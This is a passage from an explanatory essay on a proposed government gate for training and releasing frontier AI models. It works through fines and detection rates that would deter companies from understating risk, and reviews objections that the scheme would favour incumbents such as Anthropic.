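Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks this is close to a licence to train. Under it, a company that reported a high risk estimate could lose a training run as well as a release. On its own, that would strengthen the incentive to understate risk, but the government's tests are meant to reduce the benefit of a false report.

If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models whose developers understate the risk, a company that understates has a 20% chance of gaining $250 million, or $50 million on average. If it is caught, it faces the delay anyway and pays a fine. A fine of $62.5 million is enough to remove the profit, compared with $2.5 billion when the company has already released the model and the chance of detection is 10%. Good testing before release therefore greatly helps a regulator that can't impose enormous fines. If the tests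 catch only 10% of these models, though, the fine has to be $2.25 billion.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. One objection is that it would protect the leading companies. If compliance costs $50 million per model, that is 0.1% of a $50 billion turnover but 10% of a $500 million one. Limiting every company's pace could also preserve the leader's advantage. Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) similarly argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei shouldn't decide how fast the race goes, because his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

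The objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the details, but a weaker reason to reject the gate. Amodei says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also thinks that compliance shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, though an incumbent might be expected to want the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A government could reduce the burden on newcomers by paying for the tests through a levy based on revenue and by applying the gate only to models with dangerous abilities.

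The details could still favour Anthropic. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a leaked draft from the company that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. If officials also had to prove that such harm was likely, a company could keep its approval because the evidence was uncertain, and it would have little reason to look for more. Requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable would give it a reason to test thoroughly.

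Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the president could still veto any such law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.
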